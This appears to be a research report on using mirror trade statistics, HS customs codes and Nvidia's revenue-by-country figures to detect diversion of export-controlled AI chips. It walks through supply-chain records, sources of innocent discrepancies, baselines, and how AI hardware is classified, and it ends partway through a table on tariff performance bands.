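# Trade records and chipmakers' revenue figures as checks on where AI chips go

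## What records exist of where AI chips go?

An AI chip is a processor for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models need in training and in use. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the American company Nvidia. A manufacturer mounts the chip on a circuit board with power and data connections to make an accelerator board. Several boards go into a server, along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and the servers go into racks in a data centre. People in the trade use "chip" or "GPU" for a bare chip, a board or a server, but customs officers have to distinguish between them because they are different goods with very different prices.

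Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated purpose is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and to limit the computing and AI work that depends on them. The controls reflect concern about China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial technology also serves the armed forces. Some critics argue that the controls push China to develop its own chips, though Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance.

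US export controls on AI chips have changed repeatedly since 2022. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the restrictions of August 2022 covered its A100 and H100 chips. In October 2023 the government added many more products, including the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries. In April 2025 it added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A January 2026 rule partly loosened the controls, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The latest change tightened them again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry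 and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, cited the risk of diversion.

Diversion means delivering a controlled chip to a place or user other than the one declared or permitted. A trader who tells the seller that a batch of servers is for Kuala Lumpur, then sends it to Shenzhen, has diverted it. So has a company in a permitted country that buys on behalf of a forbidden one. The controls are hard to enforce because they apply to sales and do not verify where chips end up. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile network, makes this point about recent smuggling prosecutions. In those cases, investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

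### From the wafer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, so a single accelerator passes through several firms. Its ownership, invoices and customs entries follow different paths almost from the start.

Production begins in Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC forms circuits on a silicon wafer that yields individual dies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that this step takes place roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC invoices Nvidia for the work, but there is no customs entry because the wafer is still in Taiwan.

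Packaging comes about eight weeks later. The logic die does the arithmetic, but it needs very fast memory close by. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to put the die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a single base. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory and invoice Nvidia for it. When the stacks come from South Korea, they generate the first customs entries, a Korean export and a Taiwanese import. Both entries describe the goods as memory, and nobody could tell from them which accelerator the memory was for or where that accelerator would eventually go.

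Nvidia then has contract manufacturers assemble and test the product; its annual report names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Who owns the parts at this stage depends on the contract. The newsletter Culpium, in *There's a Whole Lot of Taiwanese AI Winners Not Called TSMC*, describes the usual industry arrangement, in which the client picks the components, the contractor buys them with its own money, and the client pays for them in the price of the finished product. A component can therefore be sold and invoiced twice without leaving Taiwan. If the assembly plant is abroad, Taiwan records an export of chips even when Nvidia owns them throughout and has made no sale. Such exports may become more common, since Nvidia reports that its supply chain, now mainly in Asia, is expanding into the United States and Latin America.

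Nvidia then sells the hardware as modules, larger subsystems or complete racks. The company that buys from the chipmaker is the *direct customer*, often a server maker or distributor rather than the firm that will run the machines. Nvidia invoices this customer and books the revenue. A server maker that buys boards owns them, builds them into servers and invoices its own customer.

That customer may not be the final buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes end customers buying from Nvidia itself, from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, or from resellers. The resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world, and they get their stock from a few large distributors. Each resale produces an invoice, but a server can pass through three owners in one warehouse without a new customs entry, because customs entries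 are made only when goods cross a border.

Finally, the server is flown to the country where the data centre is. An exporter files a declaration in Taiwan, and an importer files one in the destination country. If the server stays there, customs has no further reason to record it.

### The two public records

Customs declarations are confidential in most countries, but statistical agencies add them up and publish monthly totals for trade in each product with each partner country. These totals show value and often quantity or weight, but not the names of senders or receivers.

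Trade records list products under an *HS code*, an international customs classification number. The first six digits are common to all countries, and each country may add more. AI servers share their six-digit codes with ordinary computers, which is a serious problem for tracking them. Many countries also distinguish *re-exports*, which are imported goods that are exported again without substantial change. For example, a server that Malaysia imports from Taiwan and then sends on to Indonesia is a Malaysian re-export.

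Customs data are useful as a check because two governments measure the same trade. Taiwan publishes its exports to Malaysia, and Malaysia publishes its imports from Taiwan. These paired figures are called *mirror statistics*. They should differ somewhat, because exporting countries generally report the *FOB value*, the value of the goods at the exporting border, while importing countries generally report the *CIF value*, the value at the importing border including freight and insurance. The difference that remains after allowing for freight and insurance is the *mirror gap*. People look for mirror gaps because concealment can produce them, but timing, classification and transit trade also produce them without any wrongdoing.

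The other public record comes from the chipmakers. Companies with shares listed in the United States publish accounts every quarter, and these often include a breakdown of revenue by country. For the three months to 26 April 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported the following:

| Country | Revenue, $ million |
|---|---|
| United States | 63,769 |
| Taiwan | 12,006 |
| China (including Hong Kong) | 4,550 |
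| Other | 1,290 |
| Total | 81,615 |

Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, so these figures don't show where the chips went. Nvidia warns in the same note that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. The $4,550 million for China is revenue from customers headquartered there, for all products, wherever Nvidia delivered them. Companies can also assign revenue by billing address or place of delivery, and Nvidia has changed its method.

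More detailed records exist, but the public cannot see them. US exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and the border agency can all consult these filings. The filings would still miss relevant shipments that never pass through the US, such as a server flown straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### One order, four countries

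Trade records and chipmakers' revenue figures can differ widely even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose an American cloud company is equipping a data centre in Malaysia. It buys accelerator boards from an American chipmaker for $70 million and has the bill sent to its subsidiary in Singapore, which handles purchasing for the region. The chipmaker delivers the boards from a factory in Taiwan to a contractor, also in Taiwan, that the cloud company has hired to build the servers. The finished servers are worth $100 million when they leave Taiwan, and freight and insurance to Malaysia cost another $1 million.

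Where did the chips go?

| Record | Country | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's revenue, by customer's headquarters | United States | $70 million |
| Chipmaker's revenue, by billing location | Singapore | $70 million |
| Chipmaker's revenue, by ship-to location | Taiwan | $70 million |
| Taiwan's exports (FOB) | to Malaysia | $100 million |
| Malaysia's imports (CIF) | from Taiwan | $101 million |
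| Customs statistics of Singapore and the United States | no entry | none |

Every line is correct. Even the amounts differ, because the revenue figures cover only the boards, while the customs figures cover whole servers. An analyst who found $70 million of chip revenue listed under Singapore, but no matching import in Singapore's customs data, might well suspect that the goods had been smuggled elsewhere, when in fact they never entered Singapore.

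Nvidia has described a real arrangement similar to this example. When members of Congress questioned its large Singapore revenue, the company answered that the figure reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the products went elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. Whether or not that answer is sufficient, the arrangement it describes is ordinary, and even the November 2026 rule allows for it. Morrison Foerster notes that qualifying end users with an American parent are excluded from the new Malaysian and Singaporean licence requirements, provided that the exporter reports the transaction.

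Small changes to the order alter which country the revenue is recorded under, even when the machines go to the same place. If the cloud company had bought complete servers from a Taiwanese server maker, which had itself bought the boards from the chipmaker, the chipmaker would have recorded the sale under Taiwan by headquarters, by billing address and by delivery. None of the sale would be recorded under Singapore or the United States, though the servers would still be in the same hall in Malaysia.

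Now suppose the buyer is a front, and half the servers go on to China after reaching Malaysia. The chipmaker's revenue does not change on any basis, because it booked the sale months ago. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia and Malaysia's imports from Taiwan still agree. Only the onward shipment can leave a trace, and it should be recorded as a Malaysian re-export and a Chinese import. If the smuggler hides or mislabels the servers when they leave Malaysia but the Chinese buyer declares them accurately, China's import figure for servers will be too high relative to Malaysia's export figure, which creates a mirror gap. If both declare them accurately, there is no gap, but the servers appear openly in the trade between the two countries, and an analyst can ask what they are. If both file the same false description, or neither files anything, the public figures for servers will not show the shipment.

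Chips can be diverted without being moved, and neither customs statistics nor the chipmaker's accounts would show it. The November rule also covers this kind of remote use. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A Malaysian data centre could enter that category by signing a new client, while its servers stayed where they were.

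For those chips, company records would be far better evidence. The congressional committee that questioned Nvidia asked for the name of every customer in China or Southeast Asia that had bought more than 499 AI processors since 2020, with quantities, dates and stated final destinations. Journalists, researchers and foreign governments usually can't demand such records, so they have to work from monthly totals that combine any diverted servers there may be with a much larger number of legitimate ones. Can these totals reveal diversion when no company discloses its records?

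## Why do trading partners' figures disagree when nothing is wrong?

When two governments record the same trade, their figures are "virtually never identical", according to CEPII's *BACI*, a French database that merges both sides' reports. A gap between Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan is therefore weak evidence of smuggling until an analyst knows how large a gap honest trade would leave.

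### Measuring the gap

Let X be the exporter's FOB value, M the importer's CIF value, and c the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the FOB value. The mirror gap is then

gap = ln(M) − ln(X) − ln(1 + c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If both governments counted the same goods at the same price, M would equal X times (1 + c) and the gap would be zero. A positive gap means that the importing country recorded more than the exporter's figure and the freight can account for. A negative gap means that it recorded less. Logarithms are convenient here because small gaps read as percentages (0.05 is about 5%), and because a doubling and a halving give gaps of the same size with opposite signs.

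In the Malaysian order described earlier, X was $100 million, M was $101 million and c was 1%, so the gap was zero. Suppose Malaysia had reported $121.2 million instead:

gap = ln(121.2) − ln(100) − ln(1.01) = 4.797 − 4.605 − 0.010 = 0.182

A log gap of 0.182 corresponds to a ratio of 1.20, so Malaysia would have recorded 20% more than expected from Taiwan's figure, or about $20 million of servers at Taiwanese export prices. If Malaysia had reported $80.8 million, the gap would be −0.223, and $20 million of servers that left Taiwan would be missing from Malaysia's records.

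The formula fails when one side reports nothing, because zero has no logarithm. This is a problem when looking for smuggling, since goods that leave one country unrecorded and enter another openly produce this pattern. Analysts can instead use the dollar difference, or divide that difference by the average of the two figures. *Methodology of U.S.-China-Hong Kong Triangular Merchandise Trade Statistic Reconciliation* (Hammer, Jones and Wang, 2013) uses the second measure, among others, for American trade with China. It reaches its maximum of 200% when one of the figures is zero.

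### Freight, dates and exchange rates

An analyst who ignores freight will find positive gaps almost everywhere. Correcting for it is hard because c is usually a guess. The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade's *The Second Phase Report on the Statistical Discrepancy of Merchandise Trade* (2012), written by American and Chinese officials, put freight and insurance on American goods bound for China at about 5%, or $5.05 billion in 2010. The officials had no direct measure, so they assumed that shipping to China cost as much as shipping from it. Hammer and colleagues assumed that it cost only 60% as much, because demand for cargo space is lower in that direction, and estimated $2.7 billion for the same year's trade. The gaps calculated under these two assumptions differ by more than two percentage points.

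For AI servers, which are very expensive for their weight, a general freight margin is probably too high. If freight costs 1% and the analyst allows 5%, the computed gap is almost four percentage points too low, which could hide nearly $40 million of servers in a billion dollars of trade. Some importing countries, including the United States and Canada, publish import values that already exclude freight, so an analyst who subtracts it from their figures creates an artificial negative gap.

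Timing matters most in monthly data. If a consignment leaves Taiwan on 30 June and clears Malaysian customs on 2 July, Taiwan records it in June and Malaysia in July, which produces a negative gap for June and a positive one for July. Over a full year the effect is small. The Joint Commission estimated it at $3.05 billion for Chinese goods arriving in the United States in 2010, or 0.8% of the import figure, even though most of those goods went by sea. Servers usually go by air, which shortens the lag to days, but a single consignment can be worth tens of millions of dollars. Adding several months together removes most of the problem, but not the effect of growth. If trade grows by 10% a month and a third of each month's exports arrive in the following month, the importer's figure stays about 3% below the exporter's for as long as the growth lasts.

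Exchange rates can raise or lower the gap. Malaysian customs officers convert dollar invoices into ringgit at an official rate, and the analyst later converts the monthly total back into dollars, perhaps at the average rate for the month. If the ringgit has lost value in between, the total comes to fewer dollars than the invoices showed, and the gap turns slightly negative.

### Made in one country, sent from another

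Larger gaps come from the rules for naming the partner country. According to UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, the UN's manual on merchandise trade statistics recommends that countries record imports by *country of origin*, where the good was made, and exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. The trading partners' records therefore don't match when goods travel through a third country. The manual also recommends that importing countries record the *country of consignment*, from which the good was last dispatched, as a second partner.

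Take a chip that needs no export licence. A Taiwanese factory makes $50 million worth and sells them to a distributor in Malaysia, which later sells them to a buyer in China. Leaving freight and the distributor's profit aside, the trade looks like this:

| Record | Partner named | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | Malaysia | $50 million |
| Malaysia's imports | Taiwan | $50 million |
| Malaysia's exports (as re-exports) | China | $50 million |
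| China's imports, by origin | Taiwan | $50 million |
| China's imports, by consignment | Malaysia | $50 million |

Malaysia's recorded exports to China include the $50 million of Taiwanese chips, but China's imports from Malaysia, recorded by origin, do not, so the gap is negative. China instead records the chips as imports from Taiwan, which never recorded sending them to China, so that gap is positive. The second gap would interest someone looking for smuggled chips, even though all the forms were filled in correctly.

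An analyst can avoid both problems by comparing Malaysia's exports with China's imports by country of consignment, if those figures are available. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a guide for statisticians who reconcile such figures, lists China among the countries that record both origin and consignment. But consignment follows the sale of the goods, which may differ from their physical route. In an example from UN Comtrade, a buyer in the United Arab Emirates sells Japanese goods to Zambia, and the goods arrive by road through Tanzania. Zambia records Japan as the origin and the Emirates as the country of consignment, but it doesn't record Tanzania, the last country the goods crossed on the way.

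Countries may also disagree about a product's origin, because each sets its own rules for deciding it. If the Malaysian company builds the chips into servers before selling them, Malaysia may count the servers as Malaysian while China still counts them as Taiwanese, or the other way round. Applied strictly, the origin rule also leads China to count Chinese goods that go to Hong Kong and come back as imports from China.

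The exporter often doesn't know where the goods will end up. If a Taiwanese seller believes that Malaysia is the final stop, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, even if the buyer has arranged for the goods to be moved to another plane in Kuala Lumpur and flown on to China without clearing Malaysian customs. Malaysia then records nothing. This creates a negative gap between Taiwan and Malaysia and a positive one between Taiwan and China, whether the exporter was deceived or simply uninformed.

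These effects can be large for a single product. In 2016 Canada reported $548 million of light vehicle exports to China, while China reported $6 million of light vehicle imports from Canada. The UN Statistics Division shows that $544 million of the Canadian figure was re-exports, vehicles made in other countries, which China would have attributed to those countries. Once the statisticians allowed for this, the two sides differed by $1 million. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) reports that American and Mexican figures for semiconductors sent from the United States to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion in 2024, and uses this as an example of how large an imbalance re-exports can cause.

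### Free zones, middlemen and suppressed entries

Countries also differ on when they count a good as an import. Under the *general trade system*, goods become imports when they cross the border, even if they go straight into a customs warehouse or a free zone, an area where traders can store or process goods without paying duty. Under the strict *special trade system*, they become imports only when they leave the warehouse or zone for the domestic market. A server that arrives in a free zone in a special-system country therefore creates a negative gap, which closes months later if a local buyer purchases the server. If a foreign buyer purchases it, the country hosting the zone never records it. The buyer's country may show an import with no matching export, which is a positive gap.

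A middleman's markup can create a gap even if the goods never pass through the middleman's country. Suppose a trader in Singapore buys servers in Taiwan for $100 million, sells them to a Malaysian company for $115 million, and has them flown directly from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur. Taiwan records the $100 million and Malaysia records the $115 million plus freight, so the gap is about +0.14. The Joint Commission attributed $22.1 billion of the 2010 difference between Chinese and American figures to markups of this kind on goods that travelled directly from China to the United States.

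That estimate deserves some suspicion. The officials compared Chinese export prices with American import prices for each product code and treated any excess in the American price as a markup. Where the Chinese value was higher, they judged the result unreasonable and excluded the code. Leaving out those codes tends to make the average markup look larger. The method also can't distinguish an honest markup from a false invoice. If an exporter understated the price to Chinese customs, the difference would also have been counted in the $22.1 billion.

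Differing product codes are easier to deal with. If the exporter declares a consignment as computer parts and the importer declares it as complete computers, the exporter's figure will be higher for parts and the importer's will be higher for computers. These gaps cancel when the analyst adds the codes together. Several codes can plausibly describe the same AI board or server, so it makes sense to start with a broad group of codes and narrow it later.

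Suppressed entries are worse, because outsiders may not know they exist. A statistical office may hide figures that would reveal one company's business, for instance by moving them to a residual code or leaving the partner country blank. Hiding exports raises the gap (reported imports minus reported exports) in the true code, and hiding imports lowers it. Trade in AI servers is an obvious candidate for suppression because it has only a few large sellers. The UN Statistics Division lists confidentiality among the causes of disagreement but does not estimate its effect, and warns that UN Comtrade lacks information on how countries conceal confidential entries.

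### What Hong Kong's figures add

Hong Kong re-exports far more goods than it makes, and its statisticians record re-exports separately from local products, by origin and by destination. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Re-exports of Goods by Major Origin and Destination*, Hong Kong re-exported about HK$3.27 trillion of goods in 2011. Goods made in Taiwan accounted for HK$212 billion of this, and goods sent to mainland China accounted for HK$1.72 trillion. To trace a product, an analyst needs origin and destination combined, such as Taiwanese goods that Hong Kong sent to the mainland, and Hong Kong can supply this for detailed product codes.

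Hong Kong's re-export figures let an analyst follow goods that pass through it. Taiwan reports an export to Hong Kong, Hong Kong reports a re-export of Taiwanese goods to China, and China reports an import from Taiwan. China's reported imports from Taiwan can therefore exceed Taiwan's reported exports to China. If the gap matches Hong Kong's re-exports of Taiwanese goods to China, it has an innocent explanation, at least as far as the statistics show, but any remainder still needs to be explained.

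American trade with China shows how much shipping routes can matter. In 2010 China reported $102.1 billion of imports from the United States, which reported $91.9 billion of exports to China. The Joint Commission had no data on the routes these goods took. It adjusted for freight, foreign goods that the United States had re-exported, and some smaller items, which widened the gap from $10.2 billion to $12.1 billion. Hammer and colleagues instead treated China and Hong Kong as a single partner. They added up American exports to both and subtracted the American goods that Hong Kong had sent on to third countries. They then added up Chinese and Hong Kong imports from the United States, counting only once the $8.6 billion of American goods that had passed through Hong Kong to the mainland. The combined import figure was $3.6 billion below the American export figure, a difference of about 3%.

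Even so, the minus sign is weak evidence of which country recorded too little, because it can change between two reasonable treatments of re-exports. Hammer and colleagues did not deduct the $6.1 billion of foreign goods that the United States had re-exported to China, although the Joint Commission had deducted such goods. Deducting them would have made the gap positive again.

Hong Kong's re-export values include the local trader's margin, which an estimate cited by Hammer and colleagues puts at around 10% for American goods going to China. The margin varies widely. Figures in an older Hong Kong Yearbook imply that re-exports as a whole were worth about 24% more than the same goods had cost to import. The Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department also excludes transhipments, which are goods that only change ships or planes on the way elsewhere. A server booked through from Taipei to Shenzhen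 via Hong Kong would therefore not appear in Hong Kong's trade statistics.

Few intermediaries are as easy to study, and UN Comtrade can't supply the missing detail because it does not hold the origin of re-exports. This may slowly improve. The UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) records that a new edition of the manual was adopted in March 2026. The draft in the UN Statistics Division's *Towards the new IMTS* (2025) encouraged countries to record the origin of the goods they re-export, and devoted a chapter to disagreements between trading partners' figures. However, encouragement is the manual's weaker form of advice, and countries may ignore it.

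### How large ordinary gaps are

Reconciliation studies, in which statisticians from both countries compare their records, give the best idea of how large these gaps normally are. The table combines results from the UN Statistics Division's account of trade between Canada and China with those of the Joint Commission. A plus sign means the importing country recorded more than the exporting country.

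| Trade | Importer's figure, $ million | Exporter's figure, $ million | Difference | Left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China to Canada, all goods, 2016 | 48,600 | 27,300 | +21,300 | +500 |
| China to Canada, mobile phones, 2016 | 3,329 | 1,362 | +1,967 | +687 |
| China to Canada, game consoles, 2016 | 500 | 804 | −304 | −590 |
| Canada to China, durum wheat, 2016 | 213 | 0 | +213 | +204 |
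| China to United States, all goods, 2010 | 364,940 | 283,290 | +81,650 | +27,300 |
| United States to China, all goods, 2010 | 102,100 | 91,880 | +10,220 | +12,080 |

Canada's published total for imports from China was 78% higher than China's total for exports to Canada, a log gap of 0.58. The United States' total was 29% higher, a log gap of 0.25. (Studies often divide by the import figure instead, which makes the American gap 22%.) Nearly all of the Canadian difference came from $20.7 billion of Chinese goods that had reached Canada through other countries, four fifths of them by value through the United States. Once the statisticians removed those goods, the two totals differed by less than 2%.

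The two countries' figures matched much less closely for individual products than for the total. After the same correction, Canada's figure for mobile phones was still 50% above China's. China had already reported sending more game consoles to Canada than Canada reported receiving, so subtracting the consoles that came through third countries from Canada's figure nearly doubled the gap. In the total, errors in one product offset errors in another, so a close match for all goods is weak evidence that the figures for any one product are accurate. Tracking AI servers requires product-level figures, which are the least reliable.

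China recorded $213 million in imports of Canadian durum wheat, while Canada recorded no exports of it to China. Freight explained only $9 million of the gap. Miscoding seems a more plausible explanation than smuggling, but the statistics can't show which is right. The UN Statistics Division tells statisticians to investigate such gaps by checking the original customs declarations and, if necessary, contacting the companies, neither of which outside researchers can do.

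The studies are also getting old. The Congressional Research Service (2020) found that the Joint Commission had produced two reconciliations, in 2009 and 2012, and had not met since May 2016. The commission's figures for 2010 cover trade that included no AI servers, so they can show how such gaps arise but not how large a normal gap is today.

### Building a baseline

Because a zero gap is so rare, analysts look for a gap that has moved from its usual level. The simplest baseline is the same country pair's past. If the gap between Taiwan and Malaysia for servers averaged 0.06 over three years and then rose to 0.20, the excess would be 0.14. Subtracting the average removes causes that stay constant, such as a fixed freight margin or a reporting rule. A gap's steadiness therefore matters more than its size. The gap that the Joint Commission could not explain in American exports to China was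 12.4% in 2008, 12.0% in 2009 and 11.8% in 2010, so a sudden jump to 20% would have stood out.

Other gaps change over time for innocent reasons. The published difference for Chinese goods going to the United States fell from 48% of the American figure in 2000 to 22% in 2010. Hong Kong's re-exports of Chinese goods to the United States barely changed over those years, from $36 billion to $38 billion, while American imports from China more than tripled, so the re-exports became a much smaller source of confusion relative to the trade. Anyone who treated the 2000 gap as normal in 2010 could have missed a very large amount of undeclared trade. By then, re-exports through Hong Kong were also no longer enough to explain the gap. Ferrantino and Wang (2008), in *Accounting for discrepancies in bilateral trade*, found a new and growing gap, $46 billion in 2005, that remained after they properly accounted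 for goods passing through Hong Kong.

The normal gap between trading partners' figures can drift over time, which is a serious problem for AI hardware because the American export controls and the boom in AI servers began at about the same time. Trade in the years before the controls, the natural baseline, was much smaller and consisted largely of other machines. New factories and new routes can change the gap as easily as smuggling can.

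Analysts account for changes that affect a whole trading relationship by adding a comparison with similar goods that need no licence. Suppose the gap for servers rises from 0.05 to 0.20 while the gap for laptops between the same two countries rises from 0.04 to 0.10. Something that affects both, perhaps a new customs procedure, seems to have added 0.06, which leaves a rise of 0.09 that is particular to servers. The result depends on the choice of comparison product. Mobile phones and game consoles are both consumer electronics, yet their gaps had opposite signs in trade from China to Canada in 2016. It is safer to pick a product whose gap has moved with the gap for servers in the past than one that merely resembles a server. Even then, an honest distributor who opens a server hub in Malaysia will change the gap for servers but not the gap for laptops.

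A third source of help is a reconciled dataset such as BACI, which combines the reports that countries send to the UN into one figure for each trade flow, covering about 200 countries and 5,000 products. In *BACI*, Gaulier and Zignago (2010) first use a statistical model to estimate freight costs from factors such as distance and the product's typical price, and subtract those costs from the import values. They then measure how far each country's reports tend to differ from its partners' reports. When two countries disagree about a flow, they give more weight to the one with the better record. An analyst can use the freight estimates, which are better than a flat 5%, and the reliability measures, which show which countries' figures are less trustworthy.

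The final figure is much less useful for finding diversion, because the method treats disagreement as error and averages it out. A country used for large-scale smuggling might simply be rated an unreliable reporter. The OECD's balanced trade dataset reassigns re-exports to the country that made the goods, so $50 million of Taiwanese chips that reached China through Malaysia would count as trade between Taiwan and China. That is a sensible way to measure who supplies whom, but it removes Malaysia, where the diversion would have happened, from the record. A smaller problem with the raw UN data is that Taiwan has no entry under its own name. UN Comtrade's *Taiwan, Province of China Trade Data* directs users to "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", a category that could in principle include other unidentified Asian trade.

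## How can AI chips be picked out in customs data?

To measure the mirror gap for AI hardware, an analyst first has to identify the hardware in the trade statistics, but no six-digit customs code contains only AI chips. Customs codes classify goods by what they are and what they do, so slow and fast processors usually share a code, even though the export controls define chips by how fast they compute.

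The main measure in the controls is *total processing performance* (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. According to Pillsbury, the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of sales to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies and Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not, but both would normally be declared under the same customs code.

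### Where the hardware lands

Most AI hardware falls under four codes:

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers, as integrated circuits | Bare GPUs | Phone processors, microcontrollers |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards | Memory modules, cases |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Servers, racks | Small desktop computers |
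| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator cards, in some countries | Sound and video cards |

Customs rulings show which code officials assign to a particular product. For decades, American officials have treated add-on boards as computer parts. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1996) put a graphics accelerator board for 3D design in 8473.30. The agency chose the same six digits in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), for a machine that attaches to a server and speeds up AI work, and in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025).

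Wang (2026) gives the fullest reasoning, in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, a judgment of the US Court of International Trade. Atlas, a cryptocurrency miner, had imported Nvidia boards built around the GA100, the chip design that Nvidia also used in the A100. Customs had classified the boards under 8473.30, but in court the government argued for 8543.90, which includes a residual line for parts of electrical machines. Wang asked whether the boards were parts or accessories, whether the machines they went into were computers, and whether use in computers was the boards' principal use, none of which depends on how many operations the chip can perform. Wang ruled that 8473.30 was correct because the boards could do nothing without a host computer, the host could still run other software, and no other single use was more common.

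The case also shows that product names can mislead. Atlas claimed a tariff exclusion whose text mentioned "accelerator modules". It lost because the exclusion covered boards that improve a computer's graphics, and Nvidia had disabled the graphics functions on Atlas's boards.

Complete machines fall under other customs codes. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) concerns Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 compute trays with four GPUs in each. The agency agreed with the importer that the rack belongs in 8471.50.0150. Four months later, in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China*, it gave the same code to a small motherboard with an AMD processor. In American statistics, a rack worth millions of dollars and a board for a desktop computer therefore differ only in value.

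The codes also cover a large amount of trade. Base's *HTS 8473.30.11 Printed circuit assemblies Duty Rate & Import Guide* (2026) puts US imports of printed circuit assemblies, which are only part of code 8473.30, at $9.1 billion in January 2026. Base also lists about $20.3 billion a month for 8471.50, the code at issue in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Request to reconsider NY N304480* (2022), a ruling about a ViewSonic personal computer module.

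American customs rulings are good evidence of how the United States interprets the shared codes, but they do not bind customs officers in Taiwan, Malaysia or China, so they are weaker evidence of which code a Taiwanese exporter will declare.

### One accelerator, several codes

An accelerator can change code each time a factory adds something to it. Suppose that Taiwan ships bare GPUs to Malaysia, a Malaysian factory mounts them on boards, and a Mexican factory builds the boards into servers for an American buyer:

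| Shipment | Code | Value |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, Taiwan to Malaysia | 8542.31 | $60 million |
| Boards, Malaysia to Mexico | 8473.30 | $70 million |
| Servers, Mexico to the United States | 8471.50 | $100 million |

The three exports add up to $230 million, although the buyer has only $100 million of servers. Looking at one code at a time avoids this double counting, but it shows Malaysia importing $60 million of processors and exporting none, which wrongly suggests that the GPUs stayed in the country or left it secretly.

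Double counting can also happen within a single code. In the GB300 ruling, a company in Mexico imports finished compute trays from Taiwan and installs them in a rack with cooling, power and network equipment. American customs classifies both the trays and the finished rack under 8471.50. If the trays are worth $3 million and the rack $3.4 million, combined exports under that code come to $6.4 million for one rack. The ruling also keeps Taiwan as the country of origin for trade-remedy duties because the work in Mexico does not turn the trays into a new product. An analyst therefore can't assume that a rack from Mexico counts as Mexican.

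If the Malaysian exporter declares the boards under 8471.80 and the Mexican importer declares them under 8473.30, the false mirror gaps cancel once the analyst adds the four codes together. Adding the codes doesn't double count the boards, because each government records each border crossing once. Double counting occurs only when the analyst adds up successive crossings in a chain.

### Do national codes separate AI hardware?

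The United States extends the shared six-digit codes to ten digits. Taiwan extends them to eleven, but the last digit is used only to catch typing errors. China publishes its figures at eight digits, and Malaysia bases its codes on an eight-digit schedule that it shares with its Southeast Asian neighbours.

Many of the digits that countries add beyond the first six reflect distinctions from older computing. The American schedule separates computer parts by whether they contain a cathode ray tube. China sorts processing units by the size class of the computer, from mainframes to microcomputers. The Southeast Asian schedule is somewhat more helpful. It separates processing units for personal computers from the rest, so an analyst can remove some irrelevant goods from Malaysia's figures. But it also has a line for audio and video cards under 8471.80, whereas American rulings put graphics boards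 in 8473.30. An analyst can therefore use the extra digits to refine one country's figure, but can't match it line by line with a trading partner's.

The United States added many statistical codes in 2026, but none for AI accelerators. USITC's July list, *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B*, adds codes for organic vodka and hydrogen-powered forklifts but none under headings 8471, 8473 or 8542. USITC's January and February changes did not affect those headings either. The next international revision takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to PRIA's *ITC Proposes Tariff Tweaks for Smoother Global Trade* (2026).

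A tariff of January 2026 did bring performance into the American schedule. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) describes a 25% duty under a special line, 9903.79.01, for goods that fall under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and contain a chip in one of two performance bands:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
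|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

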